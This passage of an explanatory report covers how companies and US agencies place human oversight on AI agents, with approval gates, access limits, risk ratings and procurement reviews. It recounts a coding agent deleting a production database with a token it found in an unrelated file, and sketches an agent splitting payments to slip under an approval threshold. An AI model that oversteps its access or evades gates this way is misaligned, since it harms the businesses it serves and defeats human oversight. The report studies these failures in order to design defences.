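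This weakly supports the reliability explanation. With 29 answers, the 38 per cent has a margin of error of about 18 points. "Core technical performance" also includes speed, scale and computing resources. Security comes under system integration, and liability under transparency and governance, so the categories don't match the four explanations. The question was about difficulties in building and running agents, and developers may have different reasons for withholding permissions. Pan and colleagues also caution that a low rank means a lower priority, not that the problem is solved.

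Risk officers might give a different ranking, because an engineer who fixes wrong refunds will call them a reliability problem, while a lawyer who handles the resulting complaints will call them a liability. The survey also covered only agents that had reached a pilot or production, so it left out any projects that legal departments had blocked before that stage. The ranking therefore probably understates how often legal concerns stop an agent.

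Interviews with the developers also suggest that better models alone may not lead to wider permissions. Some teams kept old models running beside new ones because an upgrade could break the agent's workflow, even if the new model was better on average.

### When nobody can tell whether the work is right

A company can give an agent more freedom if the company finds out about mistakes quickly. Pan and colleagues describe an insurance-approval agent for which no test can immediately show that it handled a case correctly. The team learns about errors later, through financial losses or delays in approving a patient's care. By then, the agent may have made the same mistake in many other cases.

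Building a test in advance also takes a lot of work in fields like this, because there is little public data. Interviewed teams spent months collecting examples and having experts label them. Three-quarters of the 20 teams had no formal set of test cases and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions.

Code is unusual because software can check much of it within minutes. A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, and a test suite shows whether the program still produces the expected results. If a check fails, the agent can try again before a person sees the work. Engineers can also usually restore the previous version. This may help explain why the only agent in the interviews that was free to explore was a coding agent.

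Quick feedback helps the agent as well as the company. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that agents struggled where they had no clear feedback. An agent can't repair nine in ten of its mistakes if it has no way of detecting them.

Weak checking is hard to separate from unreliable performance. Ord notes that reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, works best on tasks that software can score. Models may therefore be better at code for the same reason that companies find code easier to check. Still, reliability alone doesn't explain why companies want people to review work that the agent usually gets right. If a company can't tell which cases are wrong, it has to check many correct ones to find the errors.

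Asking an agent how confident it is offers only a partial solution to deciding when it should escalate to a person, because the agent must be able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on the general assistant tasks they had not clearly improved at making this distinction.

### Security and the PocketOS deletion

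The teams Pan and colleagues interviewed said they prioritised quality and correctness over security. But many had limited what their agents could access. Six allowed only read access, three kept agents in sandboxes or simulations, and one put a layer of restricted tools between the agent and its live systems. Another gave the agent the same permissions as its user, but found the agent could sometimes get around them. Security may have ranked lower partly because these limits were already in place.

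Access limits also protect against accidents. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, about 30 hours later. Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, gave its own account in a blog post by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

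According to Crane, the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential problem. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do. It got access with a token (a digital key) it found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, but these were instructions to the model and did not block the command.

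The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the businesses had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped its customers reconstruct the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. It also contacted lawyers. Railway later recovered the data, so the lasting damage was much smaller than Crane had feared when writing the post.

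Crane, who had created the token to manage web domains, says that every Railway token carried full permissions. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but admits that Railway's process made it easy to create one with more access than the work needed. Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent used the API, which deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

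Crane emphasises a message in which the agent, asked to explain itself, listed the rules it had broken. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its action. The agent's permissions are easier to establish and matter more. A better model might have been less likely to delete the volume, but a token limited to web domains would have made the deletion impossible. An approval gate would have let a person refuse the deletion, whereas someone watching the agent would have had nine seconds to react. The 48-hour delay would have made the deletion easy to reverse.

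The PocketOS case also shows the limits of the freedom that companies give coding agents. Tests can check the code an agent writes, but they don't protect a database that the agent can reach with a stray key. Fortune (2026) reported a similar incident, in which the engineer Alexey Grigorev temporarily lost years of course data after letting Claude Code make and carry out changes from start to finish. Neither incident shows how often such accidents happen.

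### Legal and reputational risk

New AI law doesn't seem to be the main reason for limiting agents, because in Europe the limits came first. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most of the substantive duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to high-risk systems, and that many agents may fall outside that category. Lawmakers have also delayed the high-risk duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The developers that Pan and colleagues studied were already restricting their agents in 2025, so those duties can't have required the restrictions, though companies might have been preparing for the Act, and older laws and contracts already applied.

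There is better evidence that companies worry about what outsiders will see. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 52 per cent of deployed agents mainly served the organisation's own employees. Interviewed teams said they often released agents internally first, because mistakes there did less harm and experts were nearby to correct them. Agents that dealt with outside customers had tighter limits.

An experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe shows why an internal trial may not be enough. Anthropic had Claude run a small vending business in its offices, where the agent lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to employees who asked. An improved version did much better in the offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The sums were trivial, but a newspaper published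 the story, and a bank whose agent made similar mistakes with customers' money would have more to lose.

Legal and reputational risks often add to the harm from an agent's mistake without making the mistake more likely. PocketOS, for example, called its lawyers because the agent had deleted the database. A more reliable agent or a quick way to undo its actions would also reduce this kind of legal risk. But a legal duty to have a person oversee the work applies however accurate the agent is.

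## Where do organisations put the human, and how do they choose?

One agent can take both harmless and dangerous actions. If the invoice agent files an email in the wrong folder, a clerk can move it, but a payment to a fraudster may be gone for good. A company that sets one level of oversight for the whole agent will waste people's time on harmless steps or neglect risky ones. It can avoid both problems by deciding where to put human oversight for each kind of action.

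### Rating each action

The company starts by listing everything the agent's tools and credentials allow, which may be more than the job needs. For PocketOS's coding agent, a list of what every key within its reach allowed would have included deleting a storage volume, which was not one of the tasks PocketOS wanted it to do.

The next step is to rate each action for harm, reversibility, detectability and frequency. Harm is the worst result that could plausibly follow, for outsiders as well as for the company.

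How easily an action can be reversed depends on what it leads to. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can easily reschedule them, with one that emails people outside the organisation. A change may also be hard to reverse if it creates an obligation, such as a contract or sale. The framework is the full text of the guidance that MDDI announced in January, with company case studies added in May.

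Detectability is whether anyone would notice a mistake without a review, and how soon. A supplier will probably complain if the agent wrongly rejects its invoice, but has less reason to get in touch if the agent pays it twice, so the company needs to look harder for overpayments.

Frequency determines how much time a check will take. For the invoice agent, the ratings might look like this:

| Action | Harm | Can the company undo it? | Who would notice an error? | Frequency | Placement |
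|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting invoices | Low | Yes | Accounts staff | Every invoice | Sampling |
| Putting an invoice on hold | Moderate, mostly for the supplier | Yes | The supplier | Daily | Monitoring, by a clerk who can release it |
| Paying under €5,000 | Low to moderate | Sometimes | Perhaps nobody | Thousands a month | Escalation of unusual cases, sampling of the rest |
| Paying €5,000 or more | High | Sometimes | Perhaps an auditor, months later | Hundreds a month | Approval |
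| Changing a supplier's bank details | High | Not after money has left | The real supplier, weeks later | A few a month | Prohibition |

Prohibiting an action makes sense when it could do serious harm and the agent can do its job without it. The invoice agent doesn't need to change bank details, because a person can do that after phoning the supplier. Approval suits actions that are harmful and hard to undo, but rare enough for someone to read each request properly. If there are too many requests, the company needs a rule that picks out the dangerous ones for escalation. Monitoring suits actions that a clerk can still reverse, such as putting an invoice on hold. Most other actions can go ahead, with people checking a sample.

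Deciding where to put the human is hardest when actions are harmful, permanent and frequent, with no warning signs that a rule could detect. The company can pay people to approve each one, or redesign the action. For example, the agent could queue payments at 2am for the bank to send at noon, which gives staff the morning to cancel any of them.

Dayos, a Singapore company that sells automation software, used a similar method for an agent that handles its own IT requests, according to a case study in IMDA's framework. It scored each type of request for severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, went into a tier where the agent proposes a fix and the employee who asked for help confirms it. No engineer takes part, but a reviewer regularly audits a sample of these requests. For another 30 per cent,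 such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which includes security changes and releases to live systems.

Dayos also puts access requests in its lowest tier, treating them as fully reversible. That seems too generous, because a company can withdraw an intruder's access but can't recall files the intruder has already copied. The rating should depend on whether the company can undo the harm, not just on whether it can change the setting back.

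IMDA suggests requiring approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, behaviour that is unusual for the agent, and anything users choose to add, such as purchases above a certain sum. This list is more useful as a starting point for rating actions than as a fixed rule. IMDA gives payments as an example of irreversible actions, so a person following the list literally would have to approve every invoice. But IMDA also accepts that continuously overseeing every workflow is impractical at scale, and it describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount.

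### Limits that reduce the need for approval

If software makes a harmful action impossible, nobody has to approve or refuse it. Pan and colleagues found several limits of this kind: read-only access, sandboxes, restricted tools and user-level permissions. One team's agent investigates faults in live systems and writes a bug report for engineers to review, but it cannot change the systems itself.

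The same team used a restricted interface that hides the details of the live systems from the agent. An invoice agent could similarly have a payment tool that accepts only an invoice number and looks up the amount and account in the company's records. The agent could still pay the wrong invoice, but it couldn't make up a bank account, as it could with a tool that accepts any amount and account number.

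The teams that used sandboxes ran rule-based checks before any change reached the live system. The invoice agent could prepare its payments in a copy of the accounts, where software would reject a batch if its total didn't match the invoices. These checks catch only the errors that someone has written a rule for.

If an agent has only its user's permissions, a clerk who can't open the payroll files shouldn't be able to open them through the agent. IMDA similarly recommends that users not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. Even that limit may allow far too much, because an agent that sorts invoices for the finance director does not need the director's power to move a million euros.

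Read-only access also leaves confidential data at risk. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69 per cent of deployed agents retrieved such data. An agent that can read contracts and send emails can leak the contracts without changing any records, so the company also needs to limit where the agent can send information.

Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, limits its payroll agent in several ways, according to another of IMDA's case studies. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets which employee records the agent can use, which expenses it can accept and how much it can transfer in total. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. Salaries and bank details stay inside that hardware, so an attacker who tricks the agent can't make it reveal them. The director makes one decision a month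 instead of one per employee, but an error that stays below the transfer limit could still go through.

Companies can also vary how long an approval lasts. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, reads files without asking. Permission to edit files ends with the session, but approval for a command can be permanent within a project. Permanent approval saves time, but it means the user is setting a rule for a whole category of actions instead of deciding on one. As a safeguard, CodeBuddy can ask again when a command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, such as when a command approved for fetching a web page now also writes an unexpected file.

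### What the invoice checks cost and catch

An example with invented figures helps illustrate the choice between approval, escalation and sampling. A company receives 10,000 invoices a month, and a reviewer needs four minutes to check one. Checking them all would take about 667 hours a month, roughly the work of four full-time employees.

Suppose that 8 per cent of the invoices are for €5,000 or more. If people approve only those 800, they need 53 hours. Checking a 2 per cent sample of the other 9,200 after payment, or 184 invoices, takes another 12 hours. The total is about 66 hours, a tenth of the time needed to check everything.

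Now suppose the agent gets 1 per cent of invoices wrong, whether large or small, and reviewers notice 80 per cent of the errors in the invoices they check. There are 100 errors a month, eight of them in large invoices. Reviewers catch 6.4 of those eight before payment. The sample contains about 1.8 of the other 92 errors, and reviewers find about 1.5 of them after payment. In total, about 92 of the 100 errors go unnoticed.

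Escalation could greatly improve this result. Suppose software flags 3 per cent of the smaller invoices because the bank account is new, the quantities don't match or the invoice resembles an earlier one. Checking those 276 invoices before payment would take 18 hours and, if they contain half the errors among the smaller invoices, would stop 37 more errors.

| Arrangement | Hours a month | Errors stopped before payment | Errors found later | Errors missed |
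|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every invoice | 667 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Approve large invoices, sample 2% of the rest | 66 | 6.4 | 1.5 | 92.1 |
| The same, with escalation of flagged invoices | 84 | 43.2 | 0.7 | 56.1 |

The payment threshold stops few of the wrong payments, but those account for most of the money. If large invoices average €20,000 and smaller ones €500, the 100 wrong payments add up to €206,000. Having a person approve the large invoices stops €128,000 of that, or about €2,400 per hour of review, compared with about €1,000 per hour for escalation.

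Having a reviewer approve all the smaller invoices would prevent only €60 of wrong payments per hour of review. That is just worth doing if the reviewer's time costs €40 an hour, unless suppliers would have refunded half the money anyway, in which case the review saves only €30 an hour.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The catch rate is 80 per cent in every row, although someone who checks invoices all day may notice less than someone who checks a few. The benefit of escalation also depends on whether the flags find half the errors or a tenth. A company can estimate this by having people check every invoice for a few weeks and counting how many of the errors the flags would have found.

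The sample catches so few errors that its main purpose is to measure the agent's error rate, and one month's sample measures it poorly. With 92 errors among the smaller invoices, reviewers would find none in about 23 per cent of months. If the error rate rose to 3 per cent, they would find none in only about 1 per cent of months. A month in which reviewers find no errors is therefore good evidence that the error rate has not risen sharply, though it is weak evidence that the agent is making no mistakes.

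### How splitting invoices defeats a threshold

A fraudster who knows about the €5,000 threshold can send five invoices for €4,800 instead of one for €24,000. A reviewer would have an 80 per cent chance of stopping the single invoice. None of the five needs approval, and once they are paid, the 2 per cent sample has only about an 8 per cent chance of exposing any of them.

The agent could also split a payment without any fraud. If the payment tool blocks a €6,000 payment that lacks approval, an agent instructed to clear the night's batch could send two payments of €3,000 instead.

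The company can apply the threshold to running totals, such as everything it pays to one supplier in 30 days. It should also total the payments to each bank account, because a fraudster may use several company names. But honest suppliers who send many small invoices will also reach the threshold, so people will have more payments to approve. A higher threshold for established suppliers would reduce that work but make their accounts more attractive to criminals.

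Splitting a payment into smaller ones doesn't get around a ceiling on the whole batch, like the one in Terminal 3's payroll system. The ceiling limits the total loss but doesn't show which payment is wrong.

### When an agent has earned more freedom

Under graduated autonomy, a company removes approval gates as an agent proves reliable and restores them if it becomes unreliable. An international meeting of AI safety researchers, officials and developers in Singapore in May 2026 led to ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The last principle, on human oversight, recommends relaxing approval requirements when agents demonstrate reliability, so that they earn autonomy rather than having it by default. It gives no figure for how reliable an agent has to be.

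The company can work out a figure from the cost of the gate. At four minutes an invoice and €40 an hour, each approval costs €2.67. A gate is worth that money if

error rate × catch rate × average loss per error > €2.67.

If the gate catches 80 per cent of errors and no wrong payments are refunded, it costs more than it saves on €500 invoices once the error rate falls below one in 150. For €20,000 invoices, the threshold is one in 6,000.

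The company then needs evidence that the agent has reached that level. If reviewers check *n* invoices and find no errors, a statistical rule of thumb lets the company be 95 per cent confident that the rate of errors they would notice is below 3/*n*. Because reviewers miss a fifth of errors, the company has to divide that figure by 0.8. It needs about 560 checked invoices without a detected error to remove the gate for small payments, and about 22,500 for large ones.

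At 800 large invoices a month, collecting that evidence would take 28 months. The company would probably replace the model before then, and the old model's record would be weak evidence of the new one's reliability. A good track record can justify removing the gate for small payments, but the gate for large payments is likely to stay unless the company finds another way to reduce the possible loss.

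Even 560 clean invoices may not be enough if they arrive in one quiet week from the same few suppliers. Errors tend to cluster, so the record should cover busy periods and different kinds of invoice. It also provides little evidence of how the agent would handle attacks nobody has tried yet. An agent that has paid a thousand genuine invoices correctly might still follow instructions a criminal has hidden in the next one.

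The record also depends on how carefully the reviewers checked. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take, because a low rate or quick responses may mean they are approving without looking. But a very good agent would also have a low rejection rate. Before removing a gate, the company could have a second person recheck some of the approved invoices to find out which explanation is right.

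Removing a gate in stages is safer. The company might first let small payments to suppliers it has used for years go through without approval, check a fifth of those payments afterwards, and reduce the sample to 2 per cent if the results stay good. If it went straight from checking everything to checking 2 per cent, it would lose most of its information about the agent's work just as the agent gained more freedom.

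The company should also decide in advance what will bring the gate back. One payment to an account that doesn't belong to the supplier should be enough, because the next could be much larger. A new model, tool or type of supplier should bring it back until the agent has built a new record. IMDA similarly advises organisations to define which changes will trigger a review, since a change to one agent can affect others connected to it.

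Smaller errors need a numerical trigger, because a few will occur even if the agent is performing acceptably. With a monthly sample of 184 small invoices, the company could restore the gate if reviewers find four or more errors. At the acceptable error rate of one in 150, that would happen by chance in about 2 per cent of months. If the rate rose to 3 per cent, reviewers would find enough errors to restore the gate in the first month about 64 per cent of the time. They would detect the problem sooner with a larger sample, but checking it would take more of their time.

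Companies also tie wider permissions to better safeguards. Dayos will reconsider which tasks its agent isn't allowed to do once it has validated measures such as having several agents verify an action. The drug company MSD is adding software that enforces its policies while agents run, and will not enable the highest levels of autonomy until that software is in place. Stability Solutions, a data infrastructure company, has employees vet outsiders' messages before they reach its public-facing agent. It expects to drop this check as the agent becomes safer and more reliable. None of these case studies gives an error rate at which the company would change its rules.

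### When the agent reaches a gate

An approval gate protects the company only if the agent stops there. Microsoft addressed this in a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, released in September 2026. The education technology magazine THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Under these rules, the invoice agent should leave a €6,000 invoice unpaid until someone approves it, and not split the payment in two to avoid the gate.

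Microsoft intends its 37-page draft code of conduct to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft covers only the company's in-house AI (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*). It bans certain actions outright, and Microsoft is asking for feedback on it (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so a company that buys an agent in 2026 can't assume that the model follows the code.

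Singapore's IMDA advises the organisations that deploy agents on where to put approval gates and how to keep reviewers effective, whereas Microsoft's draft is about how the model itself should behave. Under the tenth principle from the Singapore meeting, developers should build ways for an agent to pause and ask for input, and deployers should choose the type of oversight for each action.

A company could follow all three, but they differ in how much they rely on the model's own conduct. IMDA prefers fixed controls in the surrounding software to instructions in a prompt, especially for higher-risk actions. Training may be more dependable than a prompt, but a payment tool that limits running totals would stop the split payment however the model behaved. The model's training matters more where nobody has written a rule, such as when an agent finds a second payment system that the company forgot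 to restrict.

IMDA also recommends that software refuse an action by default if the approver is unreachable or no approval policy covers it. This is safer than letting the action through, but if the finance manager is on holiday, invoices will go unpaid, and the company may owe late fees or lose a supplier's goodwill. Each gate therefore needs a named deputy and a deadline for decisions, or staff will be tempted to switch the gate off the first time it holds up an urgent payment.

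## What do procurement, security and legal reviewers examine, and how does limited autonomy win approval?

The head of finance may know where people should check the invoice agent's work, but usually can't put the agent into use without other departments' agreement. Procurement, security, data protection and legal staff each look for a different kind of harm, and any of them may be able to hold up the project. They judge both the product's quality and how much the company wants to let the agent do, so the finance department can often overcome an objection by asking to let the agent do less.

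Companies divide this work differently, and a small one may give several of the jobs to one person. A full review of the invoice agent could look like this:

| Stage | Who decides | Evidence they ask for | What can stop the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake and risk rating | Risk committee, on the head of finance's proposal | Actions, systems, sums and people affected | No named owner, or a use the company forbids |
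| Vendor due diligence | Procurement | Finances, certificates, test results, suppliers, past incidents | A vendor that won't answer |
| Security review | Security team | Credentials, connections, logs, results of attack tests | A credential that nobody can narrow |
| Data protection assessment | Head of finance, advised by the data protection officer | What personal data the agent reads and where it goes | A vendor that trains its models on the data |
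| Legal review | Legal team | Contract, delegation of authority, relevant laws | Terms the company can't accept |
| Testing | Head of finance and security team | Results on the company's own invoices | Too many errors, or one very serious error |
| Sign-off | A named executive | All findings and the risks that remain | Nobody willing to accept those risks |
| Re-review after a change | Head of finance and whoever set the original conditions | Notice of the change, new tests, incident log | A failed test |

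The risk rating determines how closely the other reviewers examine a tool. A low-rated tool might need only a security questionnaire, while a high-rated one needs attack tests and a committee's approval. This gives the finance department a reason to understate what the agent can do. If finance calls it "invoice matching software" on the request form but the agent will hold a credential that can move money, the committee should base the rating on the credential.

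The security team tries to make the agent misbehave. Testers might hide an instruction in an invoice, request a payment to an unknown account, and check that the agent stops as soon as they revoke its key. The data protection officer looks mainly at what the agent reads. Invoices from self-employed suppliers contain names, home addresses and bank details, and a shared accounts mailbox may also contain an employee's sick note. The lawyers check whether any law requires a person to take part and which losses the vendor would cover.

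The company can test the agent on last year's invoices, because it already knows which ones it should have paid. Testers also need to plant new frauds, because those invoices contain only the frauds from last year. The agent can then propose payments for a month while the staff make the real ones as usual. Any difference between the proposed and actual payments shows an error by the agent or by the staff.

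Reviewers often advise without having the final say. The executive who signs may be able to overrule the security team, but doing so leaves a record of who made the decision.

### What an agent adds to an ordinary software review

A reviewer can see what a conventional accounting program does by going through its menus. An agent chooses which tools to use and in what order, so the reviewer has to consider everything its tools and credentials allow it to do.

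The agent also acts with permissions someone has given it. If it uses the finance director's login, nobody can tell from the logs whether the director or the agent made a payment, and blocking the agent will also lock out the director. Reviewers therefore usually want the agent to have its own account, with an expiry date and a person who can revoke it. They also need to look for keys the agent could find by accident, like the token that Cursor used to delete PocketOS's database.

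Some of the agent's actions affect people who never agreed to deal with it. A supplier may receive a rejection by email and not know that software wrote it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used general-purpose agents. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of telling users or outsiders by default that they were dealing with AI. Vendors of business platforms generally leave this to the customer, whose lawyers then have to decide what the agent's emails should tell suppliers.

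An approved agent can also change without the company doing anything. HubSpot's Breeze agents select their OpenAI model automatically, so a reviewer who tested one in March can't assume that it runs the same model in June. Procurement can ask for notice of changes and a way to return to the previous version, but the company still has to repeat its tests.

Finally, several companies may have built different parts of the agent. Nearly all the agents in the index rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A reseller might supply an invoice agent that runs on another company's platform, uses a third company's model and connects to a bank through a fourth company's software. The reseller may know little about how the model's developer trained it, and the developer can't foresee that a manufacturer will use it to pay suppliers. Staufer and colleagues write that the platform and the business user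 jointly produce the deployed agent, and that neither can fully see what the other contributed.

### What vendors disclose to buyers

The index gives an idea of how much a buyer can learn before contacting the vendor. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents, using public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers up to the end of 2025. Eight of the 45 concerned safety, evaluation and social impact, and 135 of the 240 entries for those eight were blank.

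Agents for business workflows had the most gaps, with 69 of their 104 safety entries blank, compared with 42 of 96 for chat-based agents. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight categories. Developers published no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and 23 had no information about outside testing. Only four had a safety report on the agent itself rather than the underlying model.

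A report on the model alone is not enough. It may show how often the model refuses dangerous requests, but the buyer also needs to know whether the payment tool accepts an unknown account and whether a hidden instruction can trigger a payment.

Security certificates were more common, and only five agents had none. A certificate such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001 is useful evidence of how a vendor protects its customers' data, but not of whether the agent performs tasks correctly, such as paying the right supplier. HubSpot had also named the firm that ran penetration tests (simulated attacks) on Breeze, but had not published the method or results.

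Four agents that act autonomously also had no documented stop option, including three for business workflows: Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. Developers of 20 other agents documented a way to pause or stop them. On some business platforms, a company can only stop every agent or withdraw the deployment, so one faulty invoice agent might force it to switch off its customer service agents too.

A vendor may have done testing even where its entries are blank. Many vendors share reports privately once a customer signs a confidentiality agreement, and a large customer can insist on seeing them. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. The index also leaves out specialised products, so a dedicated invoice agent might have better or worse documentation.

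If the vendor still can't supply the evidence, the buyer can produce it by testing the agent, restrict the agent so that the evidence matters less, or buy something else. Restricting the agent is often cheapest.

### How conditional approval works

Suppose the finance department first asks for an agent that can handle invoices from start to finish. The reviewers object, and the department rewrites the delegation of authority:

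| Subject | First request | Approved version | Who had objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Read the whole accounts mailbox | Read a mailbox used only for invoices | Data protection officer |
| Matched invoices | Pay any amount | Pay if the 30-day total to that supplier and that bank account stays under €5,000; refer the rest to the finance manager | Risk committee |
| All payments in one night | No limit | Stop at €200,000 | Risk committee |
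| Bank details | Add or change them | Never; a clerk phones the supplier | Security team |
| Disputed invoices | Email a rejection to the supplier | Draft the email for a clerk to send | Legal team |
| Credentials | Use the finance director's login | Use its own account, which can read orders and deliveries and call the payment tool | Security team |
| New model | Accept the vendor's updates | Refer every payment to the finance manager until the new model passes the company's tests | Procurement and security team |

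The payment limits lower the risk rating. In the first version, the agent could empty the company's bank account in one night. In the approved version, it can pay out at most €200,000 a night without a person's approval, and only to accounts that a clerk has registered. If the committee rates projects by the largest possible loss, the agent might fall from high risk to medium.

Other changes address one department's objection without changing the rating. The lawyers worried that the agent might accept a debt or accuse a supplier of fraud in an email. Having a clerk send the emails gives someone a chance to remove such statements, though it doesn't improve the agent's writing.

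A narrower scope can also make an assessment unnecessary. The data protection officer might want a full study of an agent that reads sick notes and staff complaints, but a short screening form may be enough if the agent reads only invoices, provided the law doesn't require more. The security team doesn't have to test how the agent changes bank details if its account can't change them.

Conditions can shift a risk to another part of the process as well as reduce it. Under the approved version, a fraudster's best chance is to persuade the clerk to register a false bank account, because the agent will then pay small invoices to it without asking for approval. The reviewers should therefore examine how the clerk verifies accounts, even though the agent isn't involved in that step.

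They should also ask whether the company has enough staff to meet the conditions. Approving the large invoices already takes 53 hours a month, and the 30-day totals will add more. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference that the department no longer had the resources for a human in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Rojas would let agents work and report back, but only with minimal privileges, a good risk management framework, prior analysis of the networks and a buffer zone around the agency's systems. Continuous monitoring would be a further check.

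These were one official's views on what would be acceptable, not the terms of a formal approval. Still, access limits are a reasonable response to a shortage of reviewers because they take little staff time. The equivalent for the invoice agent would be to replace some approvals with a much lower nightly ceiling.

### The US federal procedure

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, issued two memoranda on how US government agencies should review AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, covers using AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, covers buying it. Both exclude national security systems.

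M-25-21 has one higher tier of risk, "high-impact", which covers AI uses where the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as deciding benefit claims, diagnosing patients and screening job applicants. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can overturn that conclusion at any time.

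The definition is about rights and safety more than money. An agent that decides who gets a housing benefit would be presumed high-impact, while one that pays an agency's stationery suppliers probably would not be, even if it could lose far more money in a night. The payment agent would still need an ordinary security review.

OMB's M-25-21 requires an agency with a high-impact use of AI to test the AI before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor the AI in use, train the staff who operate it and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, the agency must also give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, and let users and the public comment.

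The impact assessment covers the AI's purpose, expected benefits, data quality, possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and costs. Someone in the agency who had no part in developing the AI must review the assessment and note any gaps. Those comments go to the official who accepts the risk, and that official must sign. If a use doesn't comply, the agency must stop using the AI function. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they were following these practices.

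An agency that buys an agent starts the review before it has chosen a vendor. M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025, and the main steps are these:

1. Staff from different fields, such as purchasing, cybersecurity, privacy and law, list the likely risks and make an early judgement about whether the use will be high-impact.
2. The agency researches the market and, where practicable, asks for demonstrations in conditions close to its own.
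3. The solicitation tells vendors, when practicable, that the use is likely to be high-impact and what documents the agency will need from them.
4. The agency tests the proposed systems as far as practicable. For independent evaluations it must use data it has defined itself, which the vendor should not be able to see.
5. The contract gives the agency the right to keep testing. OMB also encourages terms that make a vendor return to the old version if a new one performs worse.
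6. A senior official gives the system an authorization to operate, the government's standard security approval, before anyone deploys it.
7. The agency monitors the system and, where practicable, decides in advance what would make it stop using it.

The authorization to operate is separate from the risk acceptance in M-25-21, so a high-impact agent needs both. An official who finds the agent secure hasn't decided whether it treats benefit claimants fairly. The White House (2025) nevertheless says in a fact sheet that the policy uses the existing process for government IT instead of creating new layers of approval, which is largely true for low-impact uses.

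M-25-21 also exempts pilots from the seven practices if they are limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies them, and people can opt in and out where possible. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable. The exemption makes sense because an agency has to try an agent to learn how it performs. But OMB sets no maximum size or length for a pilot, so chief AI officers could treat the same project very differently depending on how cautious they are.

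The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system with a written finding that following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision, and must report it to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year.

### What changed in 2026

Both memoranda were still on the White House list in July 2026, with no replacement. The changes have come from additions to them.

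OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies for large language models. Agencies must now ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way to report biased outputs. These requirements are meant to check that models are truthful and politically neutral, so vendors do not have to document how an agent uses credentials or whether it stops for approval. OMB also accepts that an agency buying through a reseller may get less information, depending on how willing the model's developer is to cooperate.

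In June 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many agencies, proposed a revised contract clause for language models that process government data. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), contractors would have to give 30 days' notice of planned material changes and report incidents affecting the data within 72 hours. The notice would give an agency time to repeat its tests before the AI agent changes. But a contractor could take up to 120 days after starting work to disclose which models it uses, unless the contract sets an earlier date, so a security team that needs to know the model before approving the agent would have to insist on one.

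### Conditions for AI in federal hiring

In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, published *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, which advises agencies to adopt AI throughout hiring, subject to detailed conditions. It approves kinds of use rather than a named agent, and each agency must still make its own decision. Agencies must publish summaries of their waivers and of their decisions that listed uses aren't high-impact. But M-25-21 doesn't require them to publish the impact assessment or the signed risk acceptance, where the conditions for a particular agent would most likely appear.

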